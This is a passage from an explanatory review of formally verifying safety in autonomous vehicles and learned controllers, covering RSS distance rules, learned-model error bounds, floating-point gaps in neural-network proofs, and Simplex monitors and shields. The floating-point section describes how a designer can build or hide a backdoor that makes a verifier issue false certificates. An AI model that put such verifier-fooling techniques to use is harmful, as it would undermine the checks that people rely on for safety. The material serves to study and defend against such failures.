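*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance, and that a situation counts as dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Two cars side by side in separate lanes therefore do not count as being in danger, even though there is no lengthwise gap between them.

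For oncoming cars, the formula adds the stopping distances of both cars. With the values in the table's first row, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need about 109 metres. This distance is enough only if the other driver brakes too. Without that assumption, the formula could not give any safe distance.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the RSS rules as leading to zero accidents if all cars follow them. If other drivers do not follow them, a car that does can still be hit, but it should not cause a collision.

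### Standards, objections and replies

The formula does not determine which values for b_max and the other limits are reasonable. The engineers' association IEEE addresses part of this question in its standard 2846, published in 2022. IEEE describes the standard as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in safety-related driving models. According to IEEE (2026), an amendment published in May of that year adds further scenarios and road users.

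A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives advice on applying the standard, including how to find and validate values for a particular scenario. IEEE states that compliance with this document "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". A manufacturer could follow the recommended process and still choose a value for b_max that some driver exceeds.

One objection to RSS is that it separates safe from unsafe situations too sharply. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests whether a car could have avoided a collision that another vehicle provoked. It replays the other vehicle's path and replaces the tested car's braking with that of a reference driver. For this driver, it prefers a model that brakes gradually harder as the risk grows, because that is closer to how people brake than an abrupt switch between safe and unsafe,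 and it keeps RSS as an additional check.

A defender of RSS can reply that a proof needs a definite boundary, but the boundary doesn't have to determine how the car normally drives. A car can start braking gently long before it reaches the RSS distance, as the control barrier function did in the earlier example. That answers the complaint about unnatural braking, but it doesn't help an investigator judge how well a human driver behaved.

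*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects to the word "responsibility" in RSS, arguing that RSS has no explicit concept of responsibility in the philosophical sense and so can't be used to assign responsibility for a past interaction. This seems right if responsibility means how much each party contributed to a collision. RSS can show that one car broke a rule, but if two cars did, it can't measure how much each contributed. The objection doesn't affect the safety proof, which depends only on the rules of conduct.

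*Algorithmic Ethics* criticises the original RSS proposal for not stating its rules in a formal logic, which makes it impossible to derive their consequences rigorously. It formalises some of the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions but leaves out the cars' equations of motion. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS with the cars' motion included, using KeYmaera X, and proves that cars do not collide when moving along the lane. This machine-checked proof covers the distance rule but assumes the limits on acceleration and braking.

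IEEE's working group argues that formal models of this kind make a car's decisions more transparent. This transparency is useful even if the chosen limits are wrong. With RSS, a regulator who thinks 6 m/s² is too optimistic can find the number and ask for 8 instead. An equally optimistic assumption inside a trained network would be much harder to find.

### Testing an assumption

In conformance testing, engineers record what the real system does and check whether the model allows it. If the model assumes braking of at least 8 m/s² and a test stop achieves only 7.6, the model is wrong and the engineers have to lower the bound. They can use recordings of traffic to test the model's limits on other drivers' behavior in the same way. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logical foundations, cites a study that calibrated the model on recordings of everyday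 driving.

*Slow Down, Move Over* automates part of this work by deriving monitors from the formal model and using them to measure how closely simulated cars match that model. When a simulation of an unverified design produces a crash, the researchers can transfer the counterexample back to the formal model. Even if the simulated cars match the model, the simulator may not closely match a real road.

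Successful tests also support a weaker claim than the proof's assumption that every stop achieves 8 m/s². If 299 independent test stops all achieve this deceleration, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of stops under the same conditions fall short. The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later driving, which is doubtful if they all took place on one test track in summer.

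### Learning the model from data

When a system's equations of motion are unknown, engineers can estimate them from measurements. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) also bounds the error of the estimate, so that a proof about the learned model can cover the real system.

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function f from noisy measurements. For each state x, it gives a best estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. The method uses a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

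$$
|\mu(x) - f(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}, \qquad \beta = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.
$$

Extreme values of the measurement noise must be no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Γ limits how much information the measurements can contain, and a bound on it is calculated from the size of the dataset. B limits a norm of f that is large if f takes large values or varies sharply.

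Some such limit is unavoidable because a finite set of measurements can't rule out a narrow spike between two data points, just as the sampled states could not rule out a spike in the cart's certificate. With 500 data points, R = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the bound on Γ gives β ≈ B + 0.26. The true function then lies within 1.26σ of the estimate if B is 1, and within 10.26σ if B is 10. The width of the error bound therefore depends almost entirely on B, which can't be read directly from the measurements.

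Skovbekk and colleagues note that earlier studies often chose such constants by rules of thumb, which undermines the guarantee. They propose computing B as the largest value of |f| divided by the square root of the smallest value of the kernel, a function that describes how strongly f at one point is related to f at another. But this formula can fail. With the kernel e^(−(x−x′)²/2), consider the function

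$$
f(x) = e^{-(x-0.1)^2/2} - e^{-(x+0.1)^2/2} \qquad \text{for } x \text{ between } -0.1 \text{ and } 0.1 .
$$

The formula gives a bound of 0.020, but the function's norm is about 0.199, ten times as large. It is therefore safer to treat B as an assumption that needs its own justification.

Once they have an error bound, the researchers divide the states into cells and calculate a range for the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. A model checker then sorts the starting cells into those that certainly meet the requirement, those that certainly do not, and those it cannot classify. In a simple example with two state variables, the ranges calculated from 100 data points were on average 48 times wider than those calculated from the true equations, and 2,000 data points reduced this to 16 times.

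In their largest example, an aircraft has to reach a goal with at least 95% probability while avoiding an obstacle. If it enters a restricted area, it must also pass through a second area before reaching the goal. The model has three state variables, and the team used 100,000 data points. After 35 hours of refining the cells, the method had proved that 49.3% of the starting states by volume meet the requirement and 26.4% do not, leaving about a quarter undecided.

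All the data came from simulations with normally distributed noise, so the noise assumption was true by construction. A real sensor may read 0.1 too high every time, and extra measurements would then reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong function. The method also assumes that f stays the same, but f would change if the aircraft's mass or control surfaces changed after the team collected the data.

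### The operational design domain

Engineers can also make an assumption true by operating the system only in conditions that satisfy it. The operational design domain lists the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, these might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. In the perception study of a landing aircraft, the algorithm similarly excluded the sun angles at which glare hid the runway.

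Under IEEE 3321, choosing the domain is part of applying the driving standard, because the relevant scenarios and road users depend on the domain. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define a domain for each learned component and relate it to the conditions in which the complete system will operate. The component's training and test data must represent this domain. An applicant therefore needs night images if the domain includes night landings, and otherwise needs a way to keep the system from being used at night.

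The declared domain is described in words such as "dry", but the proof depends on numbers, such as a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², so somebody has to show that the words imply the numbers. A dry road can have loose gravel or spilled oil on it, so "dry" alone does not guarantee that deceleration. The engineer can add "clean asphalt" to the description, but then has to explain how the car will recognise clean asphalt before it needs to brake.

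Conditions can also change during a trip. If a car follows the 27.51-metre rule and a shower halves its braking while it is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, it can no longer stop in time, because it now needs 50 metres. Even a monitor that detects the rain immediately would be too late. To be safe at the edge of the domain, the car must already be keeping the larger gap when the rain begins. An engineer who doesn't want the car to keep that gap on every dry day has to assume something about how much warning there will be before rain.

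## From the verified model to the running machine

Even if the road, the weather and the other drivers behave as a proof assumes, the proof holds only if the car carries out the calculation that the engineers verified. Most proofs treat a neural network as a function of real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. The network in the car uses a fixed number of digits and runs on a particular chip, after a compiler has translated it.

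### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

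The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so its errors are much smaller, but a network adds up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits each long sum among parallel units, then adds their partial sums. Another chip or software library may split the sum differently, so the same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five standard ways of computing the same network and found that their rounding errors already differed after the first layer.

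Most verifiers use floating-point numbers too. Rounding can therefore invalidate a proof in two places, the network's calculation and the verifier's own.

### Proofs that rounding makes false

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes every ReLU unit exactly and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. They used it to prove that no change to an image within a small bound per pixel would change the network's classification. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove this, then searched for a permitted image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On the implementation with the largest rounding errors, which uses a shortcut to run faster, it succeeded for half the images.

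It was harder to get false results from CROWN because its linear bounds are looser. CROWN proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false results for those. However, when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they produced a network for which CROWN's result was false on all five implementations.

A malicious designer can do much more damage. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 comes out as 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) builds small networks in which large numbers cancel like this. With all three solvers tested, MIPVerify lost the small remainder and reported that the network puts every input in the same class, although the running network does not. The rounding error works as a switch, so the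 actual behaviour can differ from the verified behaviour by as much as the designer likes. The paper also shows how to hide such a switch in an ordinary network as a backdoor that MIPVerify misses. Slightly changing the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates for a network that runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that checks networks using exact fractions. He added a huge constant inside a digit classifier and cancelled it in the last layer. With real numbers this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The classifier was still right 98.33% of the time, and the program still certified 9,549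 of 10,000 test images. For at least 24 of these, the running network gave a different classification to an altered image within the certified range. For a similar classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

Because different machines add numbers in different orders, a network of this kind could also behave well on the computer where engineers test it and badly on the one in the car.

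### Claims that survive, and the price of a margin

Certificates for ordinary networks are much more reliable, provided that the property holds by a clear margin. Murray ran the same search on three untampered classifiers and found no false certificates at the usual bounds, which allow an image to move a distance of 0.141 to 0.3. He found false ones only for images very close to a decision boundary and distances of about two millionths or less. With 16-bit numbers, these distances reached 0.009. A search can miss cases, so these results support the certificates but don't prove them correct.

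Murray obtains a proof by adding a margin for rounding. Let m be the computed lead of the winning class over a rival, ε the distance an image may move, and L a bound on how fast the lead can change with distance. The usual check requires m > Lε. The new one requires

$$
m > L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon ,
$$

where E₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead for the original image, and E_ε bounds it for every image within the distance ε. Both terms are needed because the argument goes from the computed lead to the exact one at the original image, and back again at the changed image.

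Each check takes a few milliseconds, so the main drawback is that fewer images can be certified. For handwritten digits, the certified share of test images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, although using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 33.0%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images.

The margin also depends on how the machine rounds. Murray avoided running the networks in the software library TensorFlow because its 32-bit arithmetic replaces very small numbers with zero, which the main theorem does not allow. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state such requirements explicitly.

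A controller with a continuous command usually needs only a tiny margin. If rounding changes the braking car's acceleration by at most 0.001 m/s², then at 20 m/s the car needs about a quarter of a millimetre more than the 27.51 metres it otherwise needs before accelerating. The errors don't build up over the drive, because the invariant holds again at each decision.

A network that picks one of several advisories is more sensitive to rounding error. If "climb" and "descend" have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the network picks. A proof for the running network then has to show that both advisories are safe wherever the scores are that close.

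### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, a 2025 paper on proof certificates, describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible because the software is so large and complex. The alternative is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method for proving that no counterexample exists. The method records the tree of cases in which each split unit is on or off. For each final case, it stores a list of multipliers that combine the linear conditions into a contradiction.

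For example, suppose a violation requires a command u of at least 3, and in one case u = 2a − b, with a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0. Multiplying a ≤ 1 by 2 and −b ≤ 0 by 1, then adding the results, gives u ≤ 2, which rules out a violation in this case. The checker only has to confirm that the tree covers every case and that each of these sums is correct.

The proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Isac and colleagues remove recorded steps that the final proof never uses. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

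The checker must also be correct. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids floating-point errors and has a formally verified core.

Such a certificate still concerns the network over real numbers, and it cannot show whether the verifier checked the right condition. The vancomycin study shows how easily it could check the wrong one. The dosing condition contains exponentials that the specification language cannot express, so Sirman and colleagues replace each one with a number slightly above or below it. The safe direction to round depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it, and the text of their paper swaps the two cases. If their program does too, it slightly underestimates the peak concentration, and Marabou could produce a valid certificate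 for the wrong condition.

### Quantisation and compilation

Engineers often quantise a network to save memory and time, replacing its numbers with ones from a short list. With 8 bits the list has only 256 values, so weights between −1 and 1 can each be off by about 0.004. A unit that adds 100 weighted inputs, each input at most 1, could then be off by about 0.4. That error is far too large to treat as ordinary rounding, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised one.

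The remedy is to verify the quantised network itself. One advantage is that its integer additions give the same result in any order, as long as the numbers don't overflow. Jia and Rinard describe how to make sums independent of order on floating-point hardware too. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the hardware's error is always below 0.005, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 gives the exact answer.

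But coarse numbers can make a network less accurate, and each rounding step adds jumps that the verifier has to handle. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that there had been much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

A compiler then turns the network into instructions for the chip. It may reorder sums or merge operations to save time, and it may contain bugs. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces preserve the behaviour of the C program. Those instructions run more slowly because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than ordinary compilers. It also doesn't produce code for graphics processors, which run many large networks.

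### Late commands and faulty hardware

The braking proof assumes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, explains why this is hard to guarantee. Caches and shared memory make a program's running time vary widely, with rare but very long delays. A time limit that covers every delay may be far longer than the program normally needs.

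Suppose the car starts to accelerate at a gap of 27.51 metres and the next decision never arrives. If the car keeps accelerating for a second cycle and then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 6.4 m/s (23 km/h). If it coasts through the second cycle instead, it still hits at about 20 km/h.

Xu and colleagues propose allowing some missed deadlines but limiting their pattern, such as to no more than one in a row. They calculate how far the system can stray from its ideal path over a limited time, but for the braking car, the invariant gives a proof without a time limit. If the controller can miss one decision but never two in a row, it may accelerate only when the gap is at least 30.05 metres, about 2.5 metres more than before. Alternatively, a timer could apply full brakes whenever a decision is late. This keeps the original distance but causes some unnecessary braking.

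Hardware faults are harder to bound. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and in the 32-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 bits to every 64 and repairs any single flipped bit among the 72. Two processors can also run the same program and compare results, which roughly doubles the hardware. They need to round identically, or harmless differences will set off alarms. Some combinations of faults can still escape detection, though less often with these measures, so an engineer has to estimate their probability.

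### The seL4 kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much of this chain a proof can cover. A kernel is the core program that gives other programs access to memory and the processor and keeps them from interfering with each other. A machine-checked proof published in 2009 shows that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what a formal specification allows. The proof rules out crashes from many common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

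The developers stated that they assumed the correctness of the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, cache management, and the hardware. For some processors, later work compared the compiled instructions with the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, while the kernel itself took about two.

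All these assumptions concern one computer, whose manufacturer publishes a description of how it should behave. A proof that a car is safe needs these assumptions and others about tyres, pedestrians and rain. Running the car's software on seL4 would help stop a faulty entertainment program from overwriting the brake controller's memory, but it would not make the controller's decisions correct.

### How large these gaps are

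The table roughly compares the departures from the model, using the braking example. For each one, it gives the extra gap, on top of 27.51 metres, that the car needs at 20 m/s to stay safe.

| Departure from the model | Extra gap |
|---|---|
| Rounding changes the acceleration by 0.001 m/s² | 0.3 mm |
| The acceleration command has only 256 possible values | 5 mm |
| The distance estimate is 2 m too long | 2 m |
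| One decision is missed | 2.5 m |
| The brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 8 | 25.5 m |

These error sizes are assumed, but they differ so much that their ranking would probably be similar for other slow mechanical systems. For a network that engineers trained themselves and run in 32-bit arithmetic, an error in the model of the brakes or the road is likely to matter far more than rounding. This is consistent with Murray's search, which found no false certificates for untampered networks at the usual bounds.

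The comparison leaves out mistakes that a rounding margin can't cover because they have no numerical size, such as a bug in the verifier or a command with the wrong meaning, like "brake" in the highway study.

The ranking also changes if the network comes from someone the engineers don't trust. That person can design the network to control how much damage a rounding error does, and a proof over real numbers doesn't protect against this.

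## Runtime monitors and verified fallback controllers

Most of the proofs described so far must be complete before the machine starts. An engineer can leave part of the checking to a runtime monitor, a program that tests during operation whether a condition needed for safety still holds. The monitor checks only the machine's current state, which is much less work than checking every state the machine might reach.

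### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that a machine could use an unverified controller safely. This controller, today often a neural network, normally runs the machine, but a monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If the command could lead to a state from which a verified fallback controller can't keep the machine safe, the monitor rejects it and the fallback takes over. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. A self-driving car's fallback might only be able to stop the car.

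Let U be the unsafe set, and let R be a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in R recoverable. For a state x and a proposed command u, let D(x, u) enclose every state the system could pass through before the next decision, and let E(x, u) enclose every state it could be in at that decision. The monitor accepts u if

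$$
D(x,u) \cap U = \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad E(x,u) \subseteq R .
$$

The first condition keeps the system safe until the next decision, and the second ensures that the fallback can still take over at that point. If the monitor rejects u, the fallback takes over immediately and keeps the system in R. The system is therefore in R at every decision.

For the braking car, the fallback is full braking, and R is the earlier invariant, in which the gap is at least the braking distance. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap below 27.51 metres and the network commands full acceleration, the monitor applies the brakes instead.

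A common shortcut is to check only the state, not the command. The engineer shrinks R by the largest change possible in one cycle, and the monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. If the car's top speed is 40 m/s, the difference between its gap and its braking distance can shrink by up to 5 metres in 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the monitor would therefore apply the brakes whenever the gap is below 30 metres, even if the network was about to brake gently.

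The engineer has to prove that the fallback keeps the system in R, that the monitor never accepts a command that breaks the condition, and that the switch always happens before a rejected command takes effect. The system also has to start in R. The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so the system stays under proper control even if that controller has bugs, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes.

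A monitor can check the commands of a network with 60 million parameters as easily as those of a small one, whereas the size of the network does matter in VerSAILLE's advance check. But the network must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time, which is a good reason to run both on a kernel such as seL4.

For many systems, nobody knows a suitable set R. The monitor can instead use reachability analysis during operation to predict where the plant could go, if the calculation finishes within the control cycle.

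### Deriving a monitor with ModelPlex

A monitor can contain mistakes. ModelPlex, which VerSAILLE uses to obtain its condition, avoids one source of mistakes by deriving the monitor from the formal model used in the safety proof.

Suppose the car was in state x at the last decision and is now in state x⁺. ModelPlex starts from the question of whether the model allows this change, which differential dynamic logic can express as

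$$
\langle \text{controller};\ \text{drive} \rangle\; (\text{state} = x^{+}) .
$$

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run" from x. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then removes the program step by step. A choice between braking and accelerating becomes an "or", a test becomes a condition on the state, and a simple differential equation becomes its solution. This leaves arithmetic that a computer can evaluate in every cycle. If the condition holds, the model has a run from x to x⁺, which the safety proof covers.

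Sometimes the prover has to replace a condition with a stricter one to finish the derivation. The monitor may then raise false alarms, but a passed check is still reliable.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer derive two monitors for a car with a bounded disturbance. The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows a command. The model monitor also checks whether the car then moved as the equations predict.

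For example, suppose the controller commands braking at 8 m/s² when the car is traveling at 20 m/s, and the model allows a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² in either direction. After 0.1 seconds, the car's speed should be between 19.1 and 19.3 m/s. If the road is slippery and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², its speed is 19.6 m/s. The controller monitor accepts the command because braking was correct, but the model monitor raises an alarm because no permitted disturbance could produce that speed.

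If the model monitor has passed every cycle so far, the car's present state is provably safe. But this result covers only past motion, and the road may become slippery in the next cycle.

A model monitor can also be too strict to be useful. When Prebet and colleagues tried one on their highway simulator, the simulated cars deviated from the formal model so often that the safeguard would have been off in most states. They replaced the monitor with a check that the cars' positions and speeds lay inside the invariant, and still had to loosen its speed limits. This looser check can't confirm that the cars move as the model assumes.

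### Shields and justified speculative control

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. The errors are acceptable in a simulator but not in a car on a public road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a shield that gives the program a list of safe actions at every step. The program may choose any of them, so the shield interferes as little as possible. The safety specification holds during and after training, however slowly the program learns.

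Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, build a shield from the two ModelPlex monitors and call the method justified speculative control. If the last movement fits the model, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts; otherwise, it may choose any action. They reason that a wrong model gives no good reason to restrict the learner to the actions it classifies as safe, so the learner is justified in speculating. They prove that the learner never reaches an unsafe state as long as the model is accurate.

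They tested the method on a simple two-car model of cruise control, in which the rear car can brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. They trained the controller with Q-learning, which stores the expected future reward for each action in each state. They then ran the learned controller from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

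| Training method | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed it steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The shield prevented every crash, as the theorem implies. Fulton and Platzer also write that it reduced the number of runs in which the car fell behind, but their table shows more than five times as many such runs with the shield, mostly because a car that crashes cannot fall behind. Among the runs without a crash, the car fell behind in about 97% with ordinary training and 96% with the shield, so the shield hardly improved the controller's ability to follow another car. The safety property doesn't require that ability.

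In a second experiment, the simulator broke the model's assumptions by shifting the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. After 100,000 training steps, the controller crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning. A modified version rewarded the learner for returning to states that fit the model. With a 50% probability of a shift, this change reduced crashes from 41 to 34. The theorem does not cover these runs, and Fulton and Platzer describe their experiments as preliminary.

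Prebet and colleagues later compared a shield with a Simplex-style monitor on the first highway network they had trained, which had failed its advance check. In the test, the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car could brake only at its guaranteed minimum. The network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a safeguard and in none with either the shield or the monitor.

When the Simplex-style monitor rejected a command, it always applied the fallback, which was braking. The shield instead used the network's next choice if that was allowed, so in 6.3% of time steps the car held its speed rather than braking.

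### Learning after deployment

If a network keeps learning after deployment, engineers who verified it beforehand have to repeat the verification after every update. With Simplex or a shield, the weights can change at any time because the safety proof doesn't depend on them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to retrain the network during operation whenever it gives a potentially unsafe command. The case studies include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

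This freedom doesn't extend to everything the monitor relies on. Retraining the network that estimates the gap may invalidate the old bound on perception error, and the monitor would then accept commands based on wrong distances.

The model itself may also need to change. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier formal methods for learning gave no guarantee once their assumptions about the environment failed. Its method, model update learning, starts with several candidate models and allows only actions that are safe in every model the data have not yet contradicted.

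Suppose the car doesn't know whether its brakes can slow it at 8 or only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it may at first accelerate only if the gap is at least 53 metres, as the weaker brakes require. Once a brake test shows 8 m/s², the car discards the other model and can use the 27.51-metre rule. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests that the learner could deliberately choose such informative actions, although this doesn't always lead to the best set of models.

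The guarantee holds only if one candidate model stays accurate throughout. If the car discards the weak-brakes model on a dry road, it will not have that model when it needs it on a wet road.

Designers can add more candidate models through updates that change a model and its proof together. For example, the braking proof holds for any positive value of B. If the brakes wear and B drops from 8 to 6 m/s², the car can use the new value in both the model and the controller's rule without a new proof. The proofs don't apply if none of the available models fits.

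### Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a monitor with a fallback on fighter aircraft since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots from flying into the ground when they lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such collisions.

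*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as an example of run-time assurance, in which the unverified controller can be a human pilot. Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. When a collision is imminent, it takes over at the last instant and performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. Acting this late avoids interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose.

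In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, written by Wetsig for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the system had saved 10 F-16s and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Edwards Air Force Base describes how it pulled up the F-16 of a student pilot who had lost consciousness under high acceleration.

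This is strong evidence that a last-moment fallback can prevent accidents in service, but weaker evidence about how often the system fails. If the 1,670 recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.18% of recoveries fail. But they averaged 16 per flight, so they were probably not independent, and engineers planned them, so they may not have resembled real emergencies. A count of saves doesn't give a failure rate either, because it leaves out any equipped aircraft that crashed.

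The record also cannot replace a proof that the manoeuvre works from every state in which the system might start it. A mast missing from the terrain map could make the system fail, however many saves it had made before. The record comes from aircraft flown by human pilots, and a learned controller might approach the ground more often or in more unusual attitudes, so a proof for that use would have to cover those states.

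### Checking a neural certificate during operation

A monitor can also do part of the work of checking a learned certificate. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) test a neural barrier function only near the states the system could soon reach. Their monitor needs a model of the plant and limits on the possible commands, but no access to the controller.

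At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. If this region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long, whatever the controller does. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the present state and an unsafe one for the boundary of the certificate's safe set. It then checks the certificate on small pieces along that boundary. On each piece, every ReLU unit in the certificate is either always on or always off, so the certificate is linear and the check is quick. A failed check raises an alarm, which can trigger a fallback.

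The monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe. Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning. Each check must then finish within ε seconds and cover the h + 2ε seconds after the reading, because the result can arrive up to ε seconds after the reading and must remain valid until the next result arrives, up to another ε seconds later. For a car that reads its state every 0.1 seconds and needs 2.5 seconds to stop, each check must cover the next 2.7 seconds.

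The test case was a satellite approaching another, modeled with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Verifying a certificate in advance took 50 seconds with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds with four layers. With eight layers of 16 units, verification had not finished after two hours. The runtime monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every certificate, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

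One certificate, with 16 layers of 16 units, had already failed the advance check. The monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A violation means that the certificate fails at some state the satellite might reach, so many of these runs might have ended safely without intervention.

This guarantee is much weaker than a proof made in advance. A passed check covers a few seconds, and the next one may fail. The theorem also requires every check to finish on time, but the published times are averages. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the edge of the safe set, and that a fallback may not react in time if the system is already about to leave that set. An engineer who uses the monitor for safety still has to prove that the fallback works from every state in which an alarm can occur.

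### Limits and the designers' replies

A monitor depends on its sensors. If a perception network misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the same network's output, the monitor will allow the vehicle to accelerate towards them. Designers can give the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, and add a safety margin to cover bounded sensor errors. A model monitor can also catch inconsistent readings. If the estimated gap to a stationary obstacle jumps from 30 to 60 metres in a tenth of a second, no motion in the model could produce that change. But if every estimate is 4 metres too long, the readings are still consistent and the monitor raises no alarm.

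A system for avoiding mid-air collisions needs to know the positions and speeds of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory successfully flight-tested a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions in 2017, but Wetsig reports that it was still not in service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging this information.

An alarm can also come too late. In the slippery-road example, a model that allows for a push of 1 m/s² lets a car travelling at 20 m/s get within about 31 metres of an obstacle before it must brake. The model monitor detects the weak brakes a tenth of a second after braking starts. By then it is too late to stop, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12.3 m/s (44 km/h). The controller monitor acts before danger arises as long as the model's bounds hold. Designers can choose wider bounds or test the brakes earlier, but wider bounds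 make the car more cautious on every trip, and an early test can't reveal a wet patch further along the road.

The fallback also depends on assumptions. Full braking assumes a certain level of grip, and it may cause a collision if a lorry is following closely. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. For the car, such a check might cover a complete plan, such as accelerating for one cycle and then braking until the car stops. If the plan passes, the car carries out the first step and stores the remaining steps. If the next plan fails the check, the car follows the stored steps.

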